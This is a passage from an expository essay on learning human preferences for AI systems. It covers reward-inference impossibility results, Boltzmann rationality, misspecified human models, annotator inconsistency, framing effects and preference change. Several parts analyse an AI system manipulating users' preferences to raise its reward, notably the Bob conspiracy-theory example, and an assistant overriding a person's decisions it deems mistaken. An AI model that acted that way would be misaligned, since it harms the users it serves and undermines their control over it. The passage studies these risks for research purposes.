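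Any pair of planner and reward that explains a person's behaviour also fully describes it, because running the planner on the reward gives the policy. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy, and the three odd explanations are barely longer than it. The maximiser consists of a program for the person's behaviour, a line that gives a reward of 1 to whatever that program would do, and a line that picks the highest reward. The minimiser adds two minus signs to this, and the habit is the behaviour program with an instruction to ignore the reward.

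A sensible explanation must also state which biases the person has and how strong they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that treats this influence as a mistake has to specify its size for each product. It also has to settle questions that the behaviour leaves open, such as whether a given choice was a mistake at all. The policy doesn't contain this information, so the sensible pair is longer than the silly ones.

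Reversing signs causes a separate problem. If we flip the sign of every reward in the correct explanation of a person and have the planner pursue the opposite of what it is given, the new rewards and planner together predict the same behaviour and are practically as simple. But an assistant that acted on the reversed rewards would do the most harm it could.

The argument depends on the programming language, which determines how long a program is. One could contrive a language in which the right explanation is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable language, in which operations like flipping a sign are short, but concede that nobody has an agreed definition of "reasonable". They also conjecture, but don't prove, that sensible explanations are long, based on examples and the failure of past attempts to find a short one. But the sign-reversal problem doesn't depend on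 that conjecture, and it is enough to show that simplicity alone can't identify what someone wants. Penalizing programs for running time as well as length doesn't solve this problem.

### Noisy rationality

The usual way out is to choose the planner in advance. The standard choice is noisy or Boltzmann rationality, named after the physicist whose formula for the energies of gas molecules has the same shape. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it roughly as follows, for a person who chooses $c$ from a set of options $C$:

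$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

The parameter $\beta$ is the person's precision. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they come closer to always taking the best option. With two options and $\beta = 1$, this is the Bradley-Terry model, whose two classic derivations also apply to the general model. Jeon and colleagues add a third derivation, which shows that the model is the most random way of choosing that keeps the average reward within a given distance of the best. A person who accepts a larger shortfall has a lower $\beta$.

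Suppose the person with the snacks now takes the biscuit 88% of the time. The formula fits if $\beta$ times the gap in reward is 2. The gap could be 1 with a precision $\beta$ of 2, or 2 with a precision of 1. Since $\beta$ and the reward appear only as a product, no number of choices can separate them. A gap of −1 with a precision of −2 fits equally well, which is the minimiser again. Engineers exclude it by requiring $\beta$ to be positive, but the choices provide no evidence for that requirement.

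For one person making one kind of choice, the scale hardly matters, because reward has no natural unit. It matters when engineers combine people. Suppose a second person takes the apple 62% of the time, so that $\beta$ times the gap is 0.5, and an assistant has to buy one snack for both. If both people have a precision of 1, the gaps are 2 for the biscuit and 0.5 for the apple, and the biscuit wins. If the second person is merely careless, with a precision of 0.2, their gap is 2.5 and the apple wins. The choices are the same in both cases. (Whether gaps belonging to different people can be added at all is a further question.)

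The model applies to actions as well as comparisons. For a single action $a$ in state $s$, the exponent uses $Q^*(s,a)$ instead of the reward, where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected total reward if the person acts in the best way afterwards. Jeon and colleagues show that many other kinds of behaviour fit the model once someone specifies the options. A demonstration is a choice among all the paths the person could have shown. Switching off a robot is a choice between letting it do what it was about to do and having it stay still from then on.

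Suppose a robot will knock over a vase if it carries on, so carrying on is worth −3 and standing still is worth 0. With a precision of 1, an onlooker should switch it off 95% of the time. If nobody does, the robot has good evidence that its plan is fine, provided the onlooker knew where the switch was. Jeon and colleagues warn that when the options are implicit, the engineer may get them wrong, and then the inferred reward can be wrong too.

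### What a wrong model of the person costs

Under Boltzmann rationality, mistakes are random, and worse ones are rarer. Real mistakes are often systematic. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student misjudged how long the work would take, but a model that assumes present bias might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night. An assistant built on that model might then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

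Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors in the model of the person are harmless. They counted an error as harmless if, with unlimited data, the inferred reward function would still have exactly the same best policies as the true one.

A model that assumes perfect decisions leaves no room for error, because it treats every mistake as the best action. Boltzmann rationality allows for much more error. It leads to the correct optimal policies as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other in every situation, regardless of how their other choices are distributed.

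Ranking all policies correctly is harder than identifying the best ones. An engineer who assumes the Boltzmann model can still get the full ranking right if $\beta$ is wrong, but this isn't guaranteed if any other part of the model is wrong. If three options are worth 3, 1 and 0, a Boltzmann chooser with $\beta = 1$ takes them 84%, 11% and 4% of the time. A person with an odd habit might take them 84%, 4% and 11% of the time. The engineer would still identify the best option but would put the other two in the wrong order. That matters whenever training can't reach the best policy and produces a worse one instead.

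Systematic errors can also make the wrong action the most common one. Someone choosing between a reward of 2 now and a reward of 3 one step later should wait if the correct discount factor is 0.9, but if they decide as though it were 0.5, they usually take the 2. An engineer who assumes 0.9 will infer that the later reward is below about 2.2, and an assistant trained on that reward won't wait either. Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong discount factor, or a wrong account of what the person believes their actions will do, removes the guarantee for all the standard models. They found the discounting result surprising because engineers tend to pick the factor somewhat arbitrarily.

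These results concern exact agreement, so a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.9 counts as a failure even if it does no practical harm. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked instead how wrong the fitted reward can be when the model of the person is slightly wrong. They measured the model's error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones.

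In the worst case, for any dataset and any tolerance, however small, one can construct a person whose behaviour stays within that tolerance of the model but whose true reward is about as far as possible from the fitted one. The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the actions in the data. In one example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1. For certain rewards, the person is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick from a tiny interval around the observed number. If the interval is narrow enough, this hardly changes the person's overall behaviour, but the only observation falls inside it.

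Human biases have no reason to land exactly on an engineer's dataset, so Hong and colleagues also looked for conditions that exclude such cases. Write $\theta^*$ for the true numbers that define the reward function and $\tilde\theta$ for the fitted ones, and $\pi^*$ and $\tilde\pi$ for the person's real and assumed behaviour. They prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big]$$

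provided that the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the reward's parameters, with $c$ measuring how sharply it curves. Roughly, if raising a parameter has begun to make an action less popular, raising it further can't make the action popular again. Many simulated biases seem to meet this condition, though the team also gives a simple navigation problem that breaks it.

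The bound is on the squared error, so engineers who want to halve the guaranteed distance between the rewards must cut the model's error to a quarter. It can also be very loose. For a short-sighted person, the team bounds the divergence by

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}\,|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward, and $\tilde\gamma$ and $\gamma^*$ the assumed and actual discount factors. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed factor of 0.99 and an actual one of 0.9, this comes to 720, which is too loose to reassure anyone by itself.

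The experiments were more encouraging. In simple grids and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the error in the inferred reward shrank as the model of the player improved. One test used recordings of ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Estimates of where they were trying to land improved as the assumed behaviour came closer to theirs. But in each experiment the unknown reward was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, and the researchers knew the right answer because the game set the goal. They also assumed from the start that the correct model would identify the reward, which sets aside the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

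Larger errors in the model can make the inferred rewards much less accurate. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and had a robot infer their rewards as if they were Boltzmann-rational. The inferences were sometimes worse than if the robot had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. In one grid, a short-sighted person walked to a small reward nearby because they couldn't see a larger one further away. The robot concluded that the distant reward couldn't be much better than the near one.

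### Learning the mistakes from data

If engineers don't know which biases people have, they might try to learn the biases along with the reward. Shah and colleagues tested this idea on simulated demonstrators who moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards. One demonstrator planned perfectly, two had different forms of present bias, and the other three were short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident, respectively. Each of the six also had a version that made Boltzmann errors.

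The team trained a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's planner, using 8,000 demonstrations. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they had to add assumptions. Every version of the method assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way in every grid. In one version, the network learned from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then inferred the rewards behind the other 1,000. In another, it started as a nearly perfect planner, then adjusted its planning and its estimates of the rewards together.

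The team scored each inferred reward function by planning perfectly with it and measuring what share of the maximum true reward the plan earned. They also checked how often each fitted model predicted the demonstrator's moves in new grids.

| How the demonstrator's planner was modelled | Reward earned, average of all 12 | Reward earned, perfect demonstrator | Moves predicted, perfect demonstrator |
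|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed perfect | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Assumed Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learned with some known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learned from a near-perfect start | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learned without either aid | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The bottom row illustrates the impossibility argument. Without known rewards or a near-perfect start, the network predicted the demonstrator's moves better than any other version, yet the rewards it found were almost worthless. Choosing between these models by how well they predicted behaviour would have meant choosing the one that was worst at finding the rewards.

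With one of the extra assumptions, learning the planner did better on average than assuming one. Shah and colleagues were still lukewarm because the network was an inaccurate planner. When they replaced it with an exact calculation, the reward earned for the perfect demonstrator rose to 98.1%. That comparison favors the exact method, whose built-in assumption was correct for that demonstrator. The exact method earned only 8.7% for a demonstrator who made Boltzmann errors, and it averaged 71.9% over all twelve demonstrators. Better networks would come closer to the exact calculation, but learning the planner would still require extra assumptions.

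If a robot knows a person's biases, their mistakes can reveal more about what they want than perfect behaviour would. Chan and colleagues give the example of a driver merging into traffic. A far-sighted driver merges between two cars whether or not they care much about speed, so the robot can't tell from the merge how much they care. A short-sighted driver tries to overtake by going off the road if they badly want to go fast, and merges if they don't, so the robot can learn from which one they do.

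In one simulation, drivers planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead and had one of four possible reward functions. A robot with the correct model of the driver gave the right reward function a typical probability of 50% after watching a driver who planned 3 steps ahead, 44% for 5 steps, and about 25% for 7 steps, which is about the same as guessing. In 20 small random environments with 64 possible reward functions, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality tested could reveal more about the reward function than perfect rationality, if present in the right degree. The exception was a bias modelled on prospect theory, which makes people more sensitive to losses than to gains.

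Random error can help for the same reason, since its frequency reveals the size of a gap in reward. But all this depends on the robot knowing roughly how the person errs. In many of the simulations, a robot that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong degree still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task. But they used only simulated humans, explaining that to test such methods on real people, researchers would need to know what those people want, which they can't find out without assuming something about how people decide.

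More recent work fits preferences and errors together for language models. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had models play three games in which private gain conflicts with the common good, such as sharing a limited resource. They fitted preferences over the player's own payoff, the other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. Separate parameters describe how the player decides: how much it discounts later consequences, how often it looks only one step ahead, how precisely it picks the best action, and whether it repeats its last move or makes choices unrelated to value.

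Fitting both parts together predicted new choices better than assuming optimal planning, and a model fitted to one game predicted choices in the others to some extent. Preferences estimated from standard questionnaire-style tasks didn't consistently predict play. Shah's network showed that good prediction doesn't guarantee the split between wants and errors is right. Abels and colleagues could partly check the split because they instructed the models to adopt 24 different profiles of priorities, and the fitted preferences broadly followed those instructions. The same check isn't possible with people, because nobody can set their preferences in advance.

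### Which assumptions are harmless

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that telling wants apart from mistakes requires normative assumptions that observation can't supply, meaning assumptions about what counts as a reasonable want or a reasonable decision. They don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions. One could reply that engineers need only use the ones that nobody would dispute.

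The best candidate assumption is that people do better than chance at getting what they want. It rules out the possibility that people perfectly minimise their own reward, and hardly anyone would object to it, but it isn't always true. In Wen and colleagues' timed reading task, people judging answers from one of the trained models did worse than chance. If an engineer assumed those people were usually right, the fitted reward would tend to favour the wrong answers.

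Assuming that people choose better than chance is also not enough to settle the disputed cases. Suppose someone keeps turning down a fair coin toss that would win them 150 or lose them 100. Counting losses double would explain their choices, since the bet would then be worth 75 − 100 = −25 to them. An assistant managing their money should decline such bets if they really do mind losses that much, but accept them if they are making an error, since a hundred bets would gain 2,500 on average. The assumption is consistent with both readings. Chan and colleagues class loss aversion as irrational, along with caring only about the best moment of an experience, but a person could defend either as what they want.

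Shah and colleagues assume that people plan the same way in every task. They call this a strong assumption, since people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks. They also assume that some rewards are known, which suits experiments where the researchers set the goal. Outside the laboratory, someone has to determine what the person wanted in those cases, which is the original problem on a smaller scale.

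Examining how a person reaches a decision may also help tell wants from mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a very strong hand who calls her opponent's bet. She may want his money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe, based on his confident play, that his hand is even better. Her reward in one case is the negative of her reward in the other. If she were a computer program, one could check whether the program predicts the winner from the cards or from his behaviour. But this check works only if the program's labels are accurate, and a brain has no labels.

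### Who may make them

Engineers now make these assumptions whenever they choose a formula, often without presenting them as judgements about anyone's values. The choice also affects how much control an assistant takes. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if an assistant maximises a person's inferred reward and models that person as less than fully rational, it can increase that reward by overriding their decisions. An assistant that counts the refused bets as errors would have a reason to place those bets even if the person objected.

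Common sense can separate wants from mistakes only where people agree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 study, Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between lotteries in which many people's answers violate the standard theory of rational choice. People disagreed about which answers were rational.

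The person who made a choice has a better claim than an engineer to decide whether it was a mistake. They can say that the doughnut was a lapse, or that they really do hate losing money that much. But their verdict is also behaviour that has to be interpreted, and it may change. When Slovic and Tversky gave people arguments for one of the answers, some changed their minds about what was rational.

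## Judgements that change with wording, order and time

People also change their answers when nobody has given them an argument. An annotator might prefer the shorter of two replies on Monday and the longer one on Thursday. They may have clicked the wrong button, been swayed by something irrelevant such as the question's wording, had no settled preference and formed a new one each time, or changed their mind. The Bradley-Terry model treats all of these as random error around a fixed reward. That is a fair description of misclicks, but more data won't remove errors from the other causes.

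### What averaging removes

Suppose 80% of careful judgements favour response A over response B, but annotators click the wrong button 20% of the time. A then wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the recorded comparisons. In general, if slips reverse a share $e$ of the answers, a true preference rate $p$ shows up as $p'$, where

$$p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

As long as $e$ is below a half, the preferred response still wins most of its comparisons, so the order of the responses stays the same. But engineers need nearly four times as many comparisons to be equally sure that A is ahead.

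Slips distort the sizes of the gaps more. With the same 20% slip rate, a 99% preference shows up as 79% and a 60% preference as 56%. The fitted gap falls from 4.6 to 1.35 for the strong preference and from 0.41 to 0.24 for the weak one, so the ratio between them falls from eleven to less than six. Engineers who know the slip rate can correct for this, as Christiano and colleagues did with their 10% allowance for random answers.

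A constant bias is worse because it can reverse the order. Suppose a short reply is 1 point better than a long one, but annotators also favour length, adding half a point per 100 words. If the long reply has 300 extra words, it comes out ahead by 0.5 points and wins 62% of comparisons. Collecting more comparisons would only measure the 62% more precisely. A reward model trained on these comparisons learns to reward length as well as quality, so the policy learns to pad its replies.

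Engineers can sometimes turn a constant bias into a random one. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. If annotators have a similar bias that adds 1 point to the reply on the right, a reply that is better by 0.5 wins 82% of the time on the right and 38% on the left. If software places that reply on each side equally often, it wins 60% of the time on average, close to the 62% it would win without the bias. Switching sides doesn't help with a length bias, because a reply's length is the same on either side.

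If people have no settled preference, there may be no correct figure to recover. Suppose they pick the more cautious of two replies 90% of the time when the instructions stress safety and 30% when they stress helpfulness. If each set of instructions is used for half the comparisons, the cautious reply wins 60% of them. If the safety instructions are used for nine in ten, it wins 84%. Neither figure measures a preference that people held before reading the instructions. A change of mind causes a similar problem. If everyone prefers A in spring and B in autumn, pooling equal amounts of data from each season makes people look indifferent when they never were.

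### Choosing, pricing and wording

*Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) provides the classic evidence that preferences depend on how the question is asked. It reports three experiments with 261 male undergraduates, who were shown pairs of bets. Each pair contained a likely bet, with a higher chance of winning, and a long shot, with a larger prize. Participants first chose one bet from each pair and later priced each bet separately. The experiments varied whether people named a buying or a selling price, and whether they played the bets for real or earned an hourly wage. People who had chosen the likely bet often put a higher price on the long shot.

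Suppose the likely bet offers a 90% chance of 10 dollars and the long shot a 30% chance of 30 dollars, so both are worth 9 dollars on average. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards for the odds. Someone who starts at 30 dollars and stops at 12 has priced the long shot above the likely bet's 10-dollar prize. People choosing between the two bets don't start from a prize in this way, so its size matters less.

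In Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, patrons of a Las Vegas casino made the same reversals while playing for real money, so the effect isn't limited to students with little at stake. If choices and prices both reflected a single number for each bet, the likely bet's number would have to be both higher and lower than the long shot's. RLHF may face the same problem. Some projects ask annotators to compare responses and others ask them to score one at a time, and the two methods could produce different rankings from the same people.

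Wording can change people's judgements even when the method stays the same. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made these framing effects famous in 1981. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) repeats a standard example in which people favour a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told its mortality rate, though the probabilities are identical. A reward function defined on outcomes must give the treatment the same score both times. A reward model that takes text as input can score the two descriptions differently and so predict people's answers well, but a system trained on those scores would learn to mention survival rather than to choose better treatments.

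In *The construction of preference*, Slovic (1995) argued more generally that people often build a preference while answering rather than report one they already had. Standard theories of rational choice assume procedure invariance, meaning that equivalent ways of asking produce the same order of options. If the orders differ, Slovic asks of preferences, "in what sense do they exist?"

Some preferences stay the same however the question is phrased. For example, someone offered 10 dollars or 1 dollar will take the 10. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept that annotators probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They expect less stable preferences on unfamiliar or value-laden questions, such as whether a reply about politics is neutral, because people have several considerations and no fixed way to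 weigh them.

### Asking the same annotator again

Developers rarely ask annotators the same question twice, so most datasets can't show how stable the answers are. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this. Participants compared two replies to a query from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten of them returned three days later and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier answers.

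When ten people compared the same pairs of replies again, they preferred the same reply as before in 68.0% of cases. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one reply "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". With so few people, the true overall rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. Not every change was a reversal, because calling the replies about the same also counted as a change.

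A person choosing between two options who gives their usual answer 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, would give the same answer twice 68% of the time. Some of the disagreement between annotators, such as InstructGPT's, could therefore come from each person's own inconsistency rather than from different preferences.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two larger datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, they score how harmful a prompt is. The team used software to find similar prompts that the same annotator had scored, and called a pair of scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. By this definition, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

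Neither rate is reliable. The team's appendix gives a rate of 54.9% for PRISM at the same similarity threshold, from 43,933 pairs. The 673 PluriHarms cases come from only seven pairs of prompts, and the team says four of those pairs aren't equivalent. In one, the first prompt asks how a school records grades, while the second asks what personal details it keeps. A careful annotator might well score the second prompt 15 points higher.

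The three pairs that the team considered equivalent are more informative:

| Subject of both prompts | Annotators whose scores differed by more than 30 | Average harm score, first wording | Average harm score, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5.0% | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 22.2% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's controls | 24.2% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

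Many annotators gave the two app prompts very different scores, but their differences cancelled out, so the averages are almost equal. The averages for the two reactor prompts differ by 15 points, and adding more annotators wouldn't close that gap. However, one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some annotators may have seen a real difference between asking how to raise reactivity rapidly and asking how to maximise power.

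The PRISM data also contain 44 cases in which someone scored the same reply to the same prompt inconsistently. One person scored a chatbot's friendly answer to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The team classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, where the person had no preference to report, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. It attributed four to confusion about the task and one to a real but unsettled view.

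These labels depend heavily on the researchers' assumptions. They counted the greeting as a non-attitude because they couldn't think of a preference anyone might have about it. As they acknowledge, an absent preference and a very unstable one can produce the same scores. Scores can also swing widely on a 100-point scale without changing which of two replies a person would choose.

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that inconsistency biases the results, since less consistent PluriHarms annotators gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average. But for this analysis they measured inconsistency by how much a person's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, compared with random sets of that person's scores. An annotator who gives a mild privacy question 20 and a serious one 90 has high variance without being inconsistent. The finding may partly mean that people who draw such distinctions give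 lower scores overall.

The team also simulated panels of five annotators. Drawing the panels from only the more consistent half of annotators, rather than from everyone, changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 17 prompts, and drawing them from only the less consistent half changed it for 11. The paper's summary gives a figure of 18.6% of prompts for the effect of removing inconsistent annotators, which is hard to reconcile with these counts.

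### Swapped choices and swapped labels

People may not notice when someone replaces their choice with the opposite one, which psychologists call choice blindness. In an early experiment with photographs of faces, participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Wu tried the same swap on an annotation task in which fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. After four of the comparisons, Wu showed them the reply they had rejected, told them they had selected it, and asked why it was better.

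Participants noticed 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. One participant who missed a swap had chosen a reply that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, then praised the rejected reply as specific and accurate, although it called Lucifer a planet. Wu used language models to sort the explanations people gave after the 182 missed swaps. The models classified 42 as clearly drawing on the rejected reply, 69 as still describing the chosen one, and 71 as too vague to tell.

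The swap came after the point at which an ordinary annotation system would have stored the annotator's choice. The experiment therefore doesn't show that annotators choose badly or that 91% of labels are wrong. The result fits Slovic's view that people hold many preferences loosely, though poor memory for an unimportant choice could also explain it. In practice, it means that a fluent explanation is weak evidence that an annotator meant their choice.

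Wu also tested how wrong labels affect reward models by flipping labels in a public set of 160,800 comparisons and training two models on it. The average gap in score between preferred and rejected replies halved when 16.3% of labels were flipped for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger. Yet flipping 10% of labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy at picking the preferred reply by only 0.9 percentage points, and flipping 30% lowered it by 4.5.

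Wu warns that engineers who check only accuracy would miss the damage. But random labelling errors should have roughly this effect. If 16.3% of labels are wrong, a 90% preference appears as 77%, and the fitted gap falls from 2.2 to 1.2 while the order stays the same.

Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing them on the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Wu argues that this is worrying because people's choices are least stable on close pairs. But hesitant annotators would pick either reply about equally often, whereas this test reversed the label on every close pair. The test therefore shows the harm from systematic error on close pairs rather than from hesitation.

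Reward models can also add biases. Flipping half of the labels removed all information about preferences from the data, yet the smaller model's scores still tended to rise with length (a rank correlation of 0.39). A reward model's preference for longer replies therefore does not prove that annotators preferred them. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) shows that reward models can even reverse their ranking when software rewords the replies without changing their meaning.

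### What random utility explains

Defenders of the standard model can reply that it has always allowed for variation in people's choices. In the random utility view, someone who picks A 75% of the time has a weak preference for A, and its strength is measurable. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such a preference can be defensible, even if the person constructed it on the spot.

This reading fits several findings. In the three-day retest, people changed their answers more often when they had only slightly preferred one reply, as the exponential rule predicts for small gaps. The scores for the two app prompts varied widely but had the same average. Wu's random flips mostly left the order unchanged.

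It doesn't explain the gambling reversals, where the method of asking pushes answers in a predictable direction, or the shift between the two reactor prompts if they really are equivalent. Defenders can extend the model to cover such effects. In the example with the long reply, an engineer could fit one term for quality and another for length, then leave out the length term when training the policy. The short reply would then score 1 higher again.

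But removing the length term requires someone to decide that length is irrelevant. Annotators may prefer longer replies because they explain more, in which case removing the term discards part of what people want. The comparisons show how much length affects choices but not how much it should, so they can't show whether the length coefficient reflects a want or a mistake.

Repeating questions would show how much of the variation in answers comes from annotators' own inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of items, which in their example adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. This would catch annotators who answer at random, but engineers would also need to vary the wording to detect framing effects. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators by consistency produces better reward models.

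### Preferences that the system changes

When someone really changes their mind, each answer was right when they gave it. If tastes drift slowly, engineers can collect new comparisons. But an assistant that talks to someone every day may cause the change itself, and its training may reward it for doing so. Even a single answer can have lasting effects. Wu cites experiments in which swapping people's choices between faces influenced their later choices, and swapping their answers about politics shifted how they intended to vote.

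*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models changing preferences by letting the reward function depend on the person's state of mind $\theta$, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change $\theta$. In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob normally rates being shown them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates being shown more at +100. If the system stops, he returns to normal.

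The best policy depends on which Bob does the rating. Suppose Bob starts out ordinary and rates doing nothing at 0:

| Who rates each step | Total to maximise | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at that step | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}$ | Convert him, if the plan covers at least three steps (−100 + 100 + 100) |
| Bob as he was at the start | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}$ | Do nothing |
| Bob as he is at the end | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}$ | Convert him, even if the plan covers only one step |

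Rewarding a system according to Bob's initial preferences can trap him in them, even though it looks like the safest choice. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to keep him one, and to convert him back if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. In another of their examples, Derek wants to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

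Carroll and colleagues match recommendation systems that maximise clicks over time with the first row of the table, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. They place standard RLHF for language models closest to the last row. Annotators judge a reply after reading it, so flattery or a confident tone may already have influenced them. RLHF also resembles a one-step plan, because it usually ignores later turns. They note that these comparisons are simplified.

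A system that plans only one step ahead can't carry out a ten-step manipulation, but it also ignores long-term harms, so it will choose clickbait. A system that plans further ahead can account for users losing trust in it, but slow influence also becomes worthwhile. If changing someone lowers reward by 100 once and then raises it by 1 per step, the gains make up for the loss after 100 steps. For a simple class of problems, Carroll and colleagues prove that a system that plans far enough ahead will always influence people if their average ratings afterwards are higher than it could otherwise achieve.

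They compare eight objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. One relies on the preferences Bob would have had without the system, and another forbids any departure from them. Neither lets the system help people improve their preferences, which may be the whole purpose of a therapy chatbot. A third treats one state of mind as authoritative, but someone has to choose which one. The team's own proposal accepts a policy only if every version of Bob rates it at least as highly as doing nothing, which in his case rules out every policy except doing nothing.

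A defender of scalar rewards could include Bob's state of mind in the description of each step, so that a single function gives every step a number. Carroll and colleagues reply that this doesn't settle which policy is best. Adding up those numbers gives the objective in the first row, under which the system converts Bob. We also can't tell from the numbers whether the influence is welcome. A person who hates exercise until it becomes a habit could have the same ratings as Bob, and many people would be glad of a system that got them started.

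These examples are all toy problems, so they show what an objective rewards, not how often deployed systems change people's preferences. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that systems can learn acceptable compromises, since people manage, without a general theory, to help friends whose preferences change.

Kanwal and Tran build on this work and propose that engineers govern how systems change preferences instead of treating preferences as a fixed target. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values, which can conflict and change at different speeds. They point out that schools and public-health campaigns shape preferences on purpose, so the standard can't be to avoid all influence. One of their conditions is that people endorse the changes on reflection. But Bob the conspiracy theorist may sincerely endorse his conversion, so this test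 still needs a rule about whose reflection counts.

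## Cyclic preferences, pooled judgements and methods without a single score

Bob's ratings conflict because the system changes him, but judgements can also conflict when nobody changes or makes a mistake. Suppose people prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle or any other.

### What the fit does with a cycle

In the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two responses' scores is the log-odds that one beats the other. The differences from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A must add up to zero, because they start and end at the same score. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* uses this to show why scores can't fit a cycle of preferences. Each log-odds in the example is log 2, or about 0.69, so the three add up to about 2.08 instead of zero.

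Fitting the model still produces scores. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the responses get equal scores and the model predicts 50% for every pair. The average loss is then 0.693 per comparison, while predicting the true probabilities would give 0.637. The difference is so small that an engineer would probably attribute it to careless annotators.

If annotators compare one pair more often than the others, the tie breaks:

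| Pair compared ten times as often as the others | Fitted scores | Order |
|---|---|---|
| None | all 0 | tie |
| A and B | A 0.29, C 0, B −0.29 | A, C, B |
| B and C | B 0.29, A 0, C −0.29 | B, A, C |
| C and A | C 0.29, B 0, A −0.29 | C, B, A |

The response outside the popular pair always ranks in the middle, because it beats one of the other responses two-thirds of the time and the other a third of the time. In the second row, the model predicts that A beats C 57% of the time, but C beats A 67% of the time. People's preferences are the same in all four rows, so the ranking reflects only how the engineers collected the data.

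In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) consider what happens when the data contain no comparisons of one pair. Without comparisons of A with C, the fitted order is A, B, C, and in this example the model predicts that A beats C 80% of the time. Without comparisons of A with B, the order is B, C, A, which moves A from first to last.

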